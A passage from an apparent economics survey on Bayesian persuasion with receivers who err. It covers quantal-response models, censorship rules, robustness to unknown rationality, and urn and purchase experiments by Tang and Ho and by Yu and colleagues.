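In the running example, X has expected utility ν, the Bayesian posterior of X, and Y has expected utility 1 − ν. So D is β(2ν − 1), and

P(chooses X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2ν − 1)))

β measures how strongly she responds to a difference in expected utility. At β = 0 she tosses a coin. At β = 10 and a posterior of 0.6, X is worth 0.2 more than Y, so the odds that she chooses it are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, which is 88%. At 0.7 the figure is 98%. At 0.5 it is 50% for every finite β.

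The size of β depends on the units of payoff. If a correct choice earned 2 points instead of 1 and the shocks stayed the same size, the same person would behave like someone with β = 20 in the original task. An estimate of β from a task with small rewards therefore applies to larger rewards only if the shocks stay the same size.

Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, point out that the formula also describes a population of people who never err. Suppose each shopper has a private taste δ for buying and buys if ν + δ is at least 1 − ν, so her threshold is (1 − δ)/2. If tastes follow a logistic distribution with scale 1/β, the same formula gives the share of shoppers who buy. For β = 10, half of them have thresholds between about 0.445 and 0.555, and nine in ten between 0.35 and 0.65.

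Total sales are the same under both readings, so the retailer could tell them apart only by watching one shopper face the same choice several times. The difference still matters for the shopper's welfare, because if she declines at a posterior of 0.62, she has made a mistake under one reading and followed her taste under the other.

### The running example at β = 10

Under the baseline rule, R appears in 80% of cases and leaves the receiver thinking the two states are equally likely. A quantal-response receiver then chooses X only half the time, and after B she chooses it about once in 22,000 times. The sender therefore succeeds in 40% of cases instead of the 80% he expected. He would do exactly as well by revealing the state, at any finite β.

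The small safety margin that resolved ties for an errorless receiver helps little here. Lowering q to 0.65 raises his success rate only to 42%.

R appears with frequency 0.4/ν, so raising ν by 1% makes R about 1% rarer. This helps the sender as long as p, the receiver's chance of choosing X after R, rises by more than 1%. If we ignore the tiny chance that she chooses X after B, the best rule is the one where these two effects balance, which happens when 2βν(1 − p) = 1. For β = 10 the solution is ν = 0.622 and p = 0.9196, since 20 × 0.622 × 0.0804 = 1.00. R then appears in 0.4/0.622 = 64% of cases, so q is (0.643 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 41%. The sender succeeds in 0.643 × 0.92 = 59% of cases.

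The graphical method still works, but the step at 0.5 becomes an S-shaped curve. The best line from the sender's payoff at ν = 0 touches this curve at 0.622. The same calculation for other values of β gives the following results.

| β | Best posterior after R | How often R is sent in Y | Sender's success, best rule | Sender's success, baseline rule | Receiver is right, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
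| 2 | 0.73 | 25% | 45% | 42% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 32% | 51% | 40% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 41% | 59% | 40% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.58 | 49% | 66% | 40% | 70% |
| 50 | 0.54 | 57% | 73% | 40% | 66% |
| No error | 0.50 | 67% | 80% | 80% | 60% |

In the last column, the receiver who never errs is right least often. This is because the sender has to give an error-prone receiver better evidence, as she does with the conservative receiver, and in all of these cases the better evidence helps the receiver more than the errors hurt. But a receiver with β near zero is right only half the time, whatever the sender tells her.

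Chen and Lin's result that a receiver's small mistakes do little harm to a well-prepared sender also covers quantal response. The table is consistent with this, but the loss is small only when β is large. Even at β = 50, the sender is seven points short of the errorless case.

### Many grades of quality

With two states, the sender only has to decide how often to send R in Y. Feng and colleagues allow any number of states but keep two actions, one of which the sender wants the receiver to take. They order the states by how much the receiver would gain or lose by taking that action. In the shop, the states are grades of quality, and the *high* states are the grades most worth buying.

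Two natural designs are *censorship* and a *direct* rule. Censorship pools the high grades into one signal, such as a quality badge, and reveals each low grade separately. A direct rule also pools the low grades, so the shopper sees only a recommendation to buy or not to buy. Either design may split one grade at the boundary between the two groups. Both designs are optimal against a shopper who makes no errors, because she refuses every low grade whether or not she can tell the low grades apart. If she chooses with error, and the sender earns the same from every purchase, censorship remains optimal at every β but the direct rule does not.

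An example shows why the high grades should be pooled. Suppose two products are equally common, one is worth 0.1 to the shopper and the other 0.5, and β is 10. If she can tell them apart, she buys the first 73% of the time and the second 99% of the time, for an average of 86%. If she cannot, she expects to gain 0.3 from either and buys 95% of the time. Pooling raises her chance of buying the weaker product by much more than it lowers her chance of buying the better one.

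The effect is reversed for low grades. Suppose one product would leave her worse off by 0.1 and the other by 0.9. If she knows which product she is being offered, she buys the first by mistake 27% of the time and almost never buys the second, so the average is about 13%. If the retailer pools them, she expects to be worse off by 0.5 and buys less than 1% of the time. A slightly bad product can still sell by mistake, but it rarely does when the retailer pools it with much worse ones.

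Her chance of buying is a concave function of her expected loss where buying is the better choice and a convex function where it is not. This leaves open how many grades the badge should cover beyond those she would be better off buying. Adding one makes the badge more common but less persuasive. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers with Tianze Wei, Feng, Ho and colleagues, gives an example in which five grades make up 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 20% of products. The shopper gains 2 and 1 from buying the best two grades, and loses 0.5, 1.5 and 3 from buying the others. For an errorless shopper, the best badge covers the top three grades and two thirds of the fourth, or 70% of all products. For a shopper with β = 2, it covers only the top three grades, or 50%. The retailer then sells 40% of the time, compared with 36% if he uses the wider badge.

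The proof that censorship is optimal uses the same S-shaped curve, with the shopper's expected loss from buying on the horizontal axis. A straight line touches the curve at the badge's average loss and crosses it again at the boundary grade (or between the last pooled grade and the first revealed one, if no grade is split). Replacing the curve to the left of the crossing with this line gives a convex graph that never lies below the original. On a convex graph the average is highest when every grade is revealed, so no signalling rule can produce more sales than the average height of the new graph over all grades. Censorship reaches this limit because the pooled grades all lie on the straight part, where pooling makes no difference, and the revealed grades lie on the original curve. Feng and colleagues make this argument with linear programming duality and note that it needs only an S-shaped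 response, not the logit formula.

The same picture explains why the sender tells a more rational receiver less. As β rises, the curve becomes steeper near zero, the line touches it closer to the point of indifference, and the badge can cover more products. An errorless shopper accepts a badge that leaves her exactly indifferent, but a shopper who errs accepts it only half the time, so the retailer prefers to leave the worst products unbadged. Feng and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that, at any β, the shopper who errs does at least as well under the rule designed for her as under the rule designed for an errorless shopper.

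More information can still hurt a receiver who errs, and the 2026 paper also contains an example. For a simple case, suppose that the probability of X is 0.75 and a free signal moves it to 0.6 or 0.9 with equal chance. An errorless receiver always chooses X and is right 75% of the time, with or without the signal. With β = 10, the receiver is right 74.7% of the time without the signal and 73.8% with it, because the signal causes more mistakes at 0.6 than it prevents at 0.9. So Good's guarantee about free information fails even though her beliefs are correct. If β instead describes differences in taste, the guarantee holds for every shopper because each makes her own best choice.

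A direct rule can lose more when there are more grades. Feng and colleagues construct a case in which every grade is bad for the shopper and worse grades are much more common, so that each grade, when revealed, contributes equally to mistaken sales. A direct rule has only two messages and can preserve the sales from only a few grades. The loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of grades, and they prove that it never grows faster. This case needs a very high β, at which all these sales are extremely rare, so the near-miss calculation above is better evidence that the distinction matters in an ordinary shop.

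### When the sender does not know β

A retailer who shows every visitor the same badge cannot adjust it to each visitor's β, but he can still use the censorship rule designed for a shopper who makes no errors. Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that, whatever β is, this rule earns him at least half of what he could have earned had he known it.

The argument compares the two rules grade by grade. The errorless badge covers at least as many products as the badge for any lower β, which leaves three cases. Products with the badge under both rules sell half the time under the errorless rule, so the other rule can at most double their sales. Products with the badge only under the errorless rule sell half the time under that rule and at most half the time under the other, where the shopper knows they are bad for her. Products revealed under both rules sell equally often. The other rule therefore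 at most doubles sales at any grade.

The running example gets arbitrarily close to this limit as β grows, because the baseline rule still earns 40% while the best rule approaches 80%. The worst case is thus a receiver who is almost perfectly rational. At β = 2, the baseline rule earns 95% of the best possible payoff, since a very erratic receiver responds weakly to any rule. The guarantee also requires the retailer to reveal the low grades. With the direct version of the errorless rule, he may earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the achievable payoff.

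In 2023 it was an open question whether any rule could do better than one half. Feng and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that a censorship rule with a somewhat narrower badge always secures at least 89.96% of the payoff available to a sender who knows β, and that no rule can guarantee more. In the running example, the sender should send R in Y about 53% of the time, which puts the posterior after R at 0.556. An errorless receiver then chooses X 72% of the time instead of 80%, and one with β = 10 does so 54% of the time instead of 59%. The sender gives up a tenth of his payoff if she never errs in order to limit his loss to about a tenth if she does.

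The sender needs only one badge and cannot hedge better by randomising between a wide and a narrow one. The proof treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks β, possibly at random. If several S-shaped curves all bend at the point of indifference, so does their average, which means that censorship is the best reply to any mixture of receivers. The sender's payoff also has a single peak as the badge widens, so a minimax theorem implies that one fixed width is best. The same holds if he wants to maximise his lowest payoff or minimise the largest absolute shortfall from what he could have earned, though the best width may differ. A retailer with a mixed clientele can therefore keep his badge format, and measuring every shopper's β would add at most 10.04% of the achievable payoff.

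### When some sales are worth more than others

All these guarantees assume that the sender earns the same from every purchase. A video platform may earn more from sponsored clips, and a search engine earns more from advertisements that people click. The 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues shows that when earnings vary, censorship can be far from optimal even if β is known.

In their example, the sender profits only from the state that is worst for the receiver. The sender does best by mixing a few cases of that state with the cases of each better state, which requires a different signal for each better state. Censorship allows each state to appear under at most two signals, so it loses most of this benefit. Its shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of states, but no faster.

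If β is unknown as well, no rule guarantees the sender any fixed share of the achievable payoff. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the receiver loses 1 in one state and 2 in the other if she takes the action the sender wants. He earns 1 only if she takes it in the worse state. She should always refuse, so he earns only when she makes a mistake. His best approach is to mix some of the cases from the worse state in with those from the other. Mixing in more gives him more chances to earn but makes her less likely to take the action. The best share to mix in is about 13% for β = 10 and 1% for β = 100. If he uses the 13% rule on a receiver with β = 100, he earns less than a thousandth of what he could have earned. The proof takes a long list of widely spaced values of β and shows that no rule can do well at all of them.

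This result concerns proportions, and the absolute amounts are tiny. With β = 10, the sender succeeds about once in a million tries under the best rule in the example. A designer who cares about total payoff can ignore such cases, although similar trouble may arise when more is at stake. Rough knowledge of β also helps. With two states and a large enough β, a designer who knows β to within a factor of K can use a rule that keeps his loss proportional to K.

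### Bounding the error instead of modelling it

Unlike quantal response, which specifies how mistakes arise, *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) specifies only how large they can be. The state is a list of numbers, the receiver's action is a linear function of her estimate of the state plus a constant, and the sender's loss is quadratic in the state and the action. Her estimate may lie anywhere within a ball or an ellipsoid around the Bayesian estimate. The sender assumes that, for each message, she makes the error that is worst for him.

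Suppose a sender knows a number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He wants the receiver to estimate 2x, like a health app designed to make users react to every change twice as strongly as the facts warrant. His loss is the squared distance between her estimate and 2x. If he reveals x and she makes no error, she estimates x and his expected loss is 1. If he says nothing, she estimates 0 and his expected loss is 4, so he reveals x.

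Now suppose the receiver's estimate can be off by up to ε. If she knows x, the worst error moves her further from 2x, and the loss is (|x| + ε)², which averages 1 + 1.6ε + ε². If she knows nothing about x, her error cannot systematically move her away from 2x, and the average loss is 4 + ε². Full disclosure remains better than silence until ε reaches 1.88, almost two standard deviations of the state.

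A third option, revealing x only when it is further than 2ε/3 from zero, beats both, because the error that revealing a smaller x can cause outweighs the benefit. With ε = 1, the sender stays silent about half the time, and his loss falls from 3.60 under full disclosure to 3.49. If the receiver makes no errors and the prior looks the same from every direction, the sender always has an optimal *linear* rule, which passes on some combinations of the numbers and withholds others. This example shows that linear rules may not be optimal when the receiver errs. Massicot and Langbort prove that a suitable linear rule still keeps the loss to at most twice the minimum, and they give a numerical method for finding one.

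Their sender generally shares less as the receiver becomes less Bayesian, which is the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found. If silence is optimal with a Bayesian receiver, it remains optimal with one who errs. When the region of possible errors grows without changing shape, the linear rule they compute never reveals more dimensions of the state than before, and usually reveals fewer. In a numerical example with three dimensions, it reveals all three when there is no error and none once ε reaches 1.7. They say this disadvantages the receiver.

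The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how evidence affects error. In quantal response, stronger evidence makes mistakes rarer, so a sender who worries about mistakes supplies more of it. In the almost-Bayesian model, the largest possible error stays the same however much the receiver knows, and telling her more creates a direction in which the worst-case error can do damage. Massicot and Langbort doubt that their result would hold without the special structure of their model, and they describe problems in which the sender always reveals something, however large the errors become. A designer would want to know whether an AI adviser's users make fewer mistakes when it gives them clearer evidence before applying either result to it.

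### What each approach asks the designer to know

Under both approaches, the designer has to know the prior and how the receiver's action depends on her beliefs. With quantal response he also needs either β, which he can estimate from choices, or the robust rule. If a shopper buys 92% of the time at a posterior of 0.622, her log-odds of buying are 2.44 and her expected gain is 0.244, so β is 2.44/0.244 = 10. Estimating β takes many choices, unlike the earlier tests for conservatism.

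A designer who models people as almost Bayesian does not need a theory of why they err. The same bound can cover bad arithmetic, a misremembered signalling rule or a poor choice of action. But the designer still has to choose the size and shape of the error region. Past data can show that a bound is too small but cannot show that it is large enough, so the choice depends partly on how cautious the designer wants to be.

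If the errors really come from one fixed trait, the sender's caution also lowers the success rate he can guarantee. In the running example, a sender who knows only that the receiver follows quantal response can guarantee at least 44% at any β by sending R in about a quarter of Y cases. If he instead assumes the worst β separately for each signal, he can guarantee only 40%, because he must assume a 50% chance of success after R and none after B, even though no receiver has both values of β at once. Massicot and Langbort acknowledge that their method is probably too conservative when the uncertainty concerns a fixed parameter.

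The guarantees for quantal response assume that the shopper's beliefs are correct, so they can fail when she updates too little. The rule that secures about 90% of the achievable payoff at every β puts the posterior after R at 0.556. A conservative shopper with χ = 0.5 who never errs in choosing then has a felt belief of only 0.478, so she never buys. A rule with a posterior of 0.6 would have sold to her 67% of the time.

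## Urn experiments that compare the two receivers

The expected-utility receiver and her error-prone counterparts can choose differently after seeing the same signal, so an experiment can distinguish between them. Tang and Ho ran one with 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half of the experiment uses the prior and payoffs of the running example.

Each worker answered 20 questions. In each, the software picked urn X or urn Y with probabilities the worker knew, then drew a ball from that urn. The worker saw the percentages of red and blue balls in each urn and the colour of the drawn ball, and guessed which urn the ball came from. The urns are the states, the ball is the signal, and the contents of the urns are the signalling rule. A correct guess earned three cents whichever urn it was, on top of 50 cents for taking part.

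This design removes two of the four ways a receiver can depart from the standard theory, leaving errors in updating and errors in choosing. The worker can see the signalling rule, and she has little reason to doubt it because no sender profits from her guess. Her attitude to risk should not matter, because a correct guess pays the same for both urns and a wrong guess costs nothing. However she values a chance of three cents, she should pick the more likely urn.

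### Equal posteriors from different priors

The prior probability of X was 0.4 for 199 workers and 0.2 for the other 201. For each prior, Tang and Ho chose eight pairs of urns so that the Bayesian posterior of X after a red ball ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Each worker saw every pair two or three times, in random order.

| Posterior of X after red | Red balls in X and in Y, prior 0.4 | Red balls in X and in Y, prior 0.2 |
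|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| 0.3 | 64% and 100% | 100% and 58% |
| 0.4 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 37% |
| 0.5 | 100% and 67% | 100% and 25% |
| 0.6 | 100% and 44% | 100% and 17% |
| 0.7 | 100% and 29% | 100% and 11% |
| 0.8 | 100% and 17% | 100% and 6% |
| 0.9 | 100% and 7% | 100% and 3% |

At a prior of 0.4, the pair with a posterior of 0.5 is the sender's best rule from the running example.

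Comparing the two groups tests Bayesian updating. In the row for 0.3, a red ball is bad news about X for workers who started at 0.4 and good news for workers who started at 0.2, but a Bayesian would end up with the same belief in either group. If workers act only on the Bayesian posterior, both groups should choose X equally often in every row, even if they make quantal-response errors in choosing. A gap between the groups therefore points to errors in updating.

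The direction of the gap depends on the error. In the row for 0.6, a conservative worker whose beliefs are pulled 30% of the way to the prior has a felt belief of 0.54 if her prior was 0.4 and 0.48 if it was 0.2. For a worker who neglects the base rate, with a = 0.5 in the Grether model, the felt beliefs for the same two priors are 0.65 and 0.75. Conservatism therefore makes the low-prior group choose X less often than the high-prior group, and base-rate neglect makes it choose X more often.

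Plotting one group's choices against the posterior tests whether its members choose without error. The choices of a Bayesian who never errs form a step at 0.5, and errors in choosing turn the step into a slope.

### What the workers did

Tang and Ho found an S-shaped curve in both groups, and the curve differed between the two priors. Workers therefore departed from the standard theory in how they updated and probably also in how they chose. The second departure is less certain because, as Feng and colleagues pointed out, consistent people with different thresholds can produce the same curve. The repeated questions could help settle this, but Tang and Ho report only the pooled shares.

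They then fitted a model that combines quantal response with affine distortion. It also assumes that a share 1 − α of workers pay no attention and guess at random. The share of workers who choose X after a red ball is then

α / (1 + exp(−β(2f − 1))) + (1 − α)/2, with f = χν* + (1 − χ)ν

where f is the felt belief, ν the Bayesian posterior and ν* the reference belief. Tang and Ho required α, β and χ to be the same in both groups but let ν* differ. Their rational model makes the same allowance for guessing and replaces the S-shaped curve with a step at 0.5. Without this allowance it would do very badly, because it would predict that nobody ever chooses the less likely urn.

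They compared the models by cross-validation. They divided the answers into five equal parts, fitted the models to four parts and measured how well the fitted models predicted the fifth, then repeated this for each part. At a prior of 0.2, the average error, a sum of squared differences between prediction and data, was 0.0506 for the behavioural model and 0.1230 for the rational one. At a prior of 0.4, the errors were 0.0417 and 0.1231.

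If each sum covers the eight shares in a group, as its size suggests, the behavioural model typically missed a share by seven or eight percentage points and the rational model by 12. Part of this is sampling noise, because with a fifth of the data each share rests on only 20 to 100 answers. On a rough calculation, noise alone would produce a summed error of about 0.025 at the higher prior and 0.045 at the lower one. The behavioural model would then be close to the best any model could do at the lower prior.

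The difference affects which posterior after R is best for the sender. At a prior of 0.4, his best posterior under the rational model is 0.5, but in the data his payoff peaked between 0.6 and 0.7. R appears in 80% of cases when the posterior is 0.5, 67% when it is 0.6 and 57% when it is 0.7. For 0.6 to beat 0.5, workers who see R must therefore be at least 1.2 times as likely to choose X at 0.6 as at 0.5. The observed peak is close to the best posterior under quantal response, which was 0.62 for β = 10 and 0.68 for β = 5. Tang and Ho report similar results at the lower prior.

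Their calculation of the sender's payoff counts only choices of X after a red ball, but workers who guess at random also choose X half the time after a blue one. Counting those choices would favour rules that produce more blue balls, which in this range are the rules with higher posteriors. The sender's best posterior is therefore unlikely to be lower than the one they report.

An S-shaped response is also a problem for methods that learn a receiver's bias from her choices. In the cautious method of Pan and colleagues, the sender weakens the evidence in small steps until the receiver first refuses. If she refuses by mistake one time in ten when the evidence is strong enough, there is a 41% chance that she will refuse at least once in five such steps. The sender would then overestimate her bias and never test the weaker evidence that would have earned him more.

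### Is the comparison fair?

The behavioural model has five free parameters (α, β, χ and two values of ν*), and the rational model has one. A model with more parameters can fit noise more easily, and cross-validation guards against this because noise in one part of the data doesn't recur in another. But each part contains answers to the same 16 questions, so cross-validation doesn't test how well the model predicts answers to new ones. A table of the average answer to each question would have 16 parameters and would probably predict about as well as Tang and Ho's model without explaining the answers. Their test therefore shows that the step function is wrong for these workers, but it gives much less support to the formula that replaced it.

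A stronger test would predict answers at a prior that the model had not seen. Tang and Ho's model cannot do this, because ν* is a free parameter at each prior and the model does not specify its value at a new prior of, say, 0.3. It would also help to add one departure at a time. A Bayesian receiver with quantal-response errors needs only α and β, and an errorless receiver with distorted beliefs needs no β. Tang and Ho compare only the simplest model with the fullest, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from each departure.

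The two parts are hard to separate. Suppose a worker has β = 10 and her beliefs are pulled 30% of the way towards even odds. At a posterior of ν, her felt belief is 0.15 + 0.7ν, so the log-odds that she chooses X are 10 × (1.4ν − 0.7), or 14ν − 7. A perfect Bayesian with β = 7 has log-odds of 7 × (2ν − 1), which is also 14ν − 7. No number of answers to Tang and Ho's questions would distinguish these two workers. More generally, the slope of the log-odds depends only on β(1 − χ), so if ν* is free, a stronger pull can offset a higher precision.

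Chen and colleagues cite these data as evidence that people update towards the prior. But a free ν* can fit a gap between the two groups in either direction, so the good fit doesn't show that the prior is what pulls their beliefs. Fixing ν* at the prior would make the hypothesis testable, because the model would then have to match one slope and two intercepts with only β and χ.

Another way to separate the errors is to ask people what they believe. *Who is More Bayesian: Humans or ChatGPT?* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which 22 people saw balls drawn from one of two cups and reported the probability that they came from cup A. The experimenters paid them by a method that rewards honesty. Each person reports a probability r, and the computer draws a number p at random between 0 and 1. If p is below r, she wins the prize if the cup was A. Otherwise she wins it with probability p. If she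 believes that A has probability b, her chance of winning is rb + (1 − r²)/2, which is highest at r = b. A report of 0.6 when the Bayesian posterior is 0.7 then counts as an error in updating, because she makes no choice between cups that could add noise. But the method works only if people understand it, and it rewards them for reporting their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

The stakes in Tang and Ho's experiment were small. At a posterior of 0.6, choosing Y instead of X cost a worker 0.6 cents on average. Over all 20 questions, a worker with a prior of 0.4 could expect a bonus of 47 cents by making no mistakes and 30 cents by clicking at random. Average pay of about $12 an hour implies that workers spent around five minutes on the task. People who stood to lose hundreds of dollars might choose more consistently, which would make the curve steeper. It is less clear that higher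 stakes would close the gap between the two priors, because someone can think hard about a base rate and still use it wrongly.

The finding that the sender should aim for a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7 is also imprecise. Tang and Ho tested posteriors only in steps of 0.1. Each relevant payoff is estimated from roughly 300 to 400 answers, so its standard error is about two percentage points, or more if answers from the same worker tend to be alike. Tang and Ho also used the same answers to choose the best rule and to measure its payoff, and did not test the rule on new workers. This tends to overstate the payoff, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

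Choosing from a short list is not a defect in itself, and *Experimental Persuasion* (Ball and Espín-Sánchez, 2021) develops a theory of it. The paper reports no laboratory study; "experiment" in its title means a test that the sender can perform, like the prosecutor's investigation. The sender picks from a given set of feasible tests and, in one version, can also commit to garbling the result. Because the theory works with the tests directly rather than with beliefs, it needs no concave envelope and allows receivers who make non-Bayesian inferences. A retailer with eight possible inspections could similarly try each one on shoppers and keep the one that leads to the most sales.

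He would need the concave envelope to extend the results to inspections he hasn't tried. This method requires that, at a given prior, any two signals with the same Bayesian posterior produce the same response. Tang and Ho's experiment can't test this requirement because it contains only one pair of urns for each prior and posterior. With a prior of 0.4, a red ball also leads to a posterior of 0.6 if 90% of the balls in X and 40% of those in Y are red. A blue ball then no longer proves Y, and workers might find the problem harder. Tang and Ho acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other ways of presenting the same information, or to realistic settings such as a shop.

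Tang and Ho call the distortion in their model "probability weighting", but the term has a different and more familiar meaning in prospect theory. In their model, the worker arrives at the wrong belief, so telling her the correct posterior should correct the error. In prospect theory, a person may know that the probability is 0.6 and still give it a different weight when she values a gamble. Their experiment could not detect this second kind of weighting, because a worker who gives more weight to higher probabilities will still prefer a 60% chance of three cents to a 40% chance of three cents.

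### Designing rules for a receiver learned from data

A designer who doubts every formula for the receiver's behaviour can train a neural network to predict it. In *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2023) built HAIDNet, which finds a signalling rule for a receiver modelled this way. Its *receiver model*, which can be a formula or a trained network, takes a prior, the receiver's payoffs, a signalling rule and a signal, and gives the probability of each action. Its *sender network* takes the prior and both parties' payoffs and produces a signalling rule.

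The receiver model stays fixed while the sender network learns. For each of many random problems, the sender network outputs a rule, and the system calculates the sender's expected payoff from the choices the receiver model predicts. It then adjusts the network slightly to raise this payoff. The adjustment depends on how the predicted choices change when the rule changes slightly, so the receiver model must be differentiable.

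An errorless Bayesian does not meet this condition. In the running example, she never chooses X once q is above 2/3, so small changes to q above that point do not affect her choice and give no indication of how to adjust the network. Yu and colleagues replace her with a quantal-response receiver with a very high β. The network learned badly when they used a high β from the start, so they raised β gradually from 10 to 1,000.

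In simulations with known solutions, HAIDNet came close to the optimum. With two states, two actions and a receiver who makes no errors, it earned 0.741 on new problems, where the best possible payoff was 0.745. With ten states, the figures were 0.820 and 0.869. Speed is its main advantage when one public signal has to persuade many people with different payoffs. Solving a single problem with 18 receivers exactly took more than 23 hours, while HAIDNet trained for a little over an hour and then solved each new problem in under a second.

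Yu and colleagues also tested what happens when the sender has the wrong β, in problems with three states and three actions. They trained a rule for each of several receivers and tried every rule on every receiver. The rule for the most rational receiver earned only 72% of the best rule's payoff when the actual β was 20. The rule for β = 50 earned at least 87% against every receiver. This fits the earlier theoretical result that a sender who leaves some margin for error loses little when he does not know β, although that result covered only two actions.

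### What happened with human buyers

For the human experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the urns with products. A worker learned how common good products were, how often the inspection reported "good" for each kind of product, and what it had reported for this one. She then decided whether to buy. She earned between 1 and 5 points for buying a good product, another amount in the same range for declining a bad one, and nothing for a mistake. The two amounts could differ, so her acceptance threshold could lie anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6.

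In the first phase, 100 workers made 20 decisions each, with random priors, payoffs and signalling rules. Yu and colleagues fitted the models on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%. They used a quarter of the fitting data to decide when to stop training the neural network. The errorless Bayesian model predicted 56.2% of the test decisions correctly, Tang and Ho's model 73.5%, and the neural network 77.0%. If the test set was a single fifth of the data, or 400 decisions, the network predicted 14 more decisions correctly than Tang and Ho's model.

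The figure of 56.2% is more informative. A quantal-response receiver with correct beliefs is always more likely to choose the better action than the worse one. If accuracy measures how often people took the action to which a model gave the higher probability, adding choice errors to the Bayesian model could not have raised its score. The jump to 73.5% would then have to come from distorted beliefs. Since the experiment gave people unequal payoffs, some of what looks like a distorted belief may be a failure to account for those payoffs.

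In the second phase, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 200 new workers to one of four signalling rules, about 50 per rule. One rule was random, and each of the others was the best rule for one of the three receiver models. Testing the chosen rules on new people corrected a weakness of the earlier experiment. The sender's payoff was the share of decisions in which the worker bought.

| The rule was designed for | Sender's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
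|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random rule) | 0.489 | 0.663 |
| An errorless Bayesian | 0.524 | 0.634 |
| Tang and Ho's receiver | 0.621 | 0.565 |
| The neural network | 0.667 | 0.532 |

Both behavioural rules led to significantly more sales than the rule designed for an errorless Bayesian. Yu and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the two behavioural rules, so the case for replacing a formula with a network is weaker than the case for dropping the rational model.

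The comparison may be unfair to the rational model in a different way from Tang and Ho's. Yu and colleagues rounded every probability in the prior and the signalling rule to the nearest 10% to make the numbers easier to read. The best rule for an errorless Bayesian leaves her exactly at her threshold, so rounding can push her below it. In the running example, rounding q from 67% to 70% lowers the posterior after R to 0.49, and even a perfect Bayesian stops buying. Rounding does less harm to a rule that leaves some margin. It may therefore explain part of the rational rule's poor result, and a sender who rounded q down might have done better.

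The network's rule also earned less than predicted. Its designers had trained five receiver networks, and the rules designed for them had predicted payoffs between 0.697 and 0.726. They chose the rule with the highest prediction, and it earned 0.667. Some shortfall is normal with this method, because searching for the most profitable rule tends to turn up rules whose payoffs the receiver model overestimates.

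### Why the buyers lost

The network's rule earned the sender the most and left buyers worst off. Compared with the rule for an errorless Bayesian, it raised the sender's payoff by 0.143 and cut the buyer's by 0.102. Quantal response alone would usually predict a gain for the buyer.

The likely explanation is that the models learned errors that a sender can exploit, such as base-rate neglect, which the retailer could exploit in the running example. Another possibility is that buyers took the word "good" at face value. The rules in the first phase were random, so the inspection sometimes reported "good" more often for bad products than for good ones. A buyer who followed the word in those cases would have gone against Bayes' rule, and a network trained on her choices would have learned that the word itself makes a purchase more likely. The red and blue balls in Tang and Ho's task did not suggest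 a choice in this way. Yu and colleagues do not report which errors their network learned, so neither explanation is established.

They recognise the danger and suggest two safeguards. The first is to add noise to the behavioural data using *differential privacy*, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. This would protect individuals but do little about an error that most people share. The second is a ban on designers making receivers significantly worse off than they would be under a policy designed for rational receivers. This ban addresses the problem more directly, and both behavioural rules in their experiment might well have violated it.

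### Laboratory games with human senders

Receivers have looked more rational in some laboratory studies. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, recruited 144 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. The sender put each of two red and three blue cards in a red or blue envelope. The receiver saw the colour of a randomly drawn envelope and guessed the colour of the card inside. The prior is therefore 0.4, as in the running example, but q can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With q = 2/3, the receiver is indifferent after R. If she then guesses red less than 75% of the time, the sender does better with q = 1/3, which raises the posterior to 2/3. Lu (2017), in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"*, reports that receivers guessed optimally more than 90% of the time.

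Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, point out that Nguyen helped receivers update their beliefs. They gave no such help in their own experiment and still found strong support for the standard theory. Their box held three red balls and seven blue, the same prior as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. The sender could reveal the colour, say nothing, or use a noisy detector that always reported red balls correctly but reported 20% of blue balls as red. Senders strongly preferred the noisy detector, as the theory predicts, and receivers followed it.

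These results do not contradict Tang and Ho's. A report of "red" from the noisy detector leaves a posterior of 0.68, well above the threshold. A receiver with β = 10 would follow it 97% of the time, and one with β = 5 would follow it 86% of the time. The sender's best rule in theory would report 43% of blue balls as red and leave the receiver indifferent, but senders could not choose it. The two receivers differ most near the threshold, and Wu and Ye's one-sender game tests them where they behave almost identically. Wu and Ye report that receivers also responded gradually to stronger signals in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021), whose experiments vary the sender's commitment.

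Errors mattered more when Wu and Ye added a second sender, who wanted the receiver to guess blue and moved after seeing the first sender's detector and its report. In theory, the first sender should then reveal everything, because the second can counter any vague report. In the experiment, first senders still used the noisy detector most often, and they earned as much with it as with full disclosure. Wu and Ye explain this with a quantal-response model, in which all three players make errors. The second sender does not always choose the best counter, and the receiver does not always believe it, so a vague report is less risky than in theory.

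A human sender can also provoke reactions that an urn cannot. Wu and Ye describe a 2018 experiment by Au and Li in which receivers responded less to the sender's information than the standard theory predicts. Au and Li attribute this to reciprocity, meaning that receivers see a sender who reveals too little as unkind and punish him by ignoring his advice. Researchers who recorded only choices could easily mistake such a receiver for a conservative one.

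Receivers may also fail to ask why a sender chose a particular signalling rule. A seller who picks an uninformative inspection may be hiding something, and a buyer who overlooks this makes a mistake before she sees any result. Guan (2024), in *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, asked receivers for their beliefs at different stages of a persuasion game to separate this strategic error from errors in probabilistic reasoning. The two errors were similar in size and largely unrelated, so a person who handles probabilities well may still be naive about the sender's motives. Tang and Ho's task measures only probabilistic reasoning, because nobody chose the urns to persuade the participants.

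## People who weigh losses, risks and rare outcomes differently

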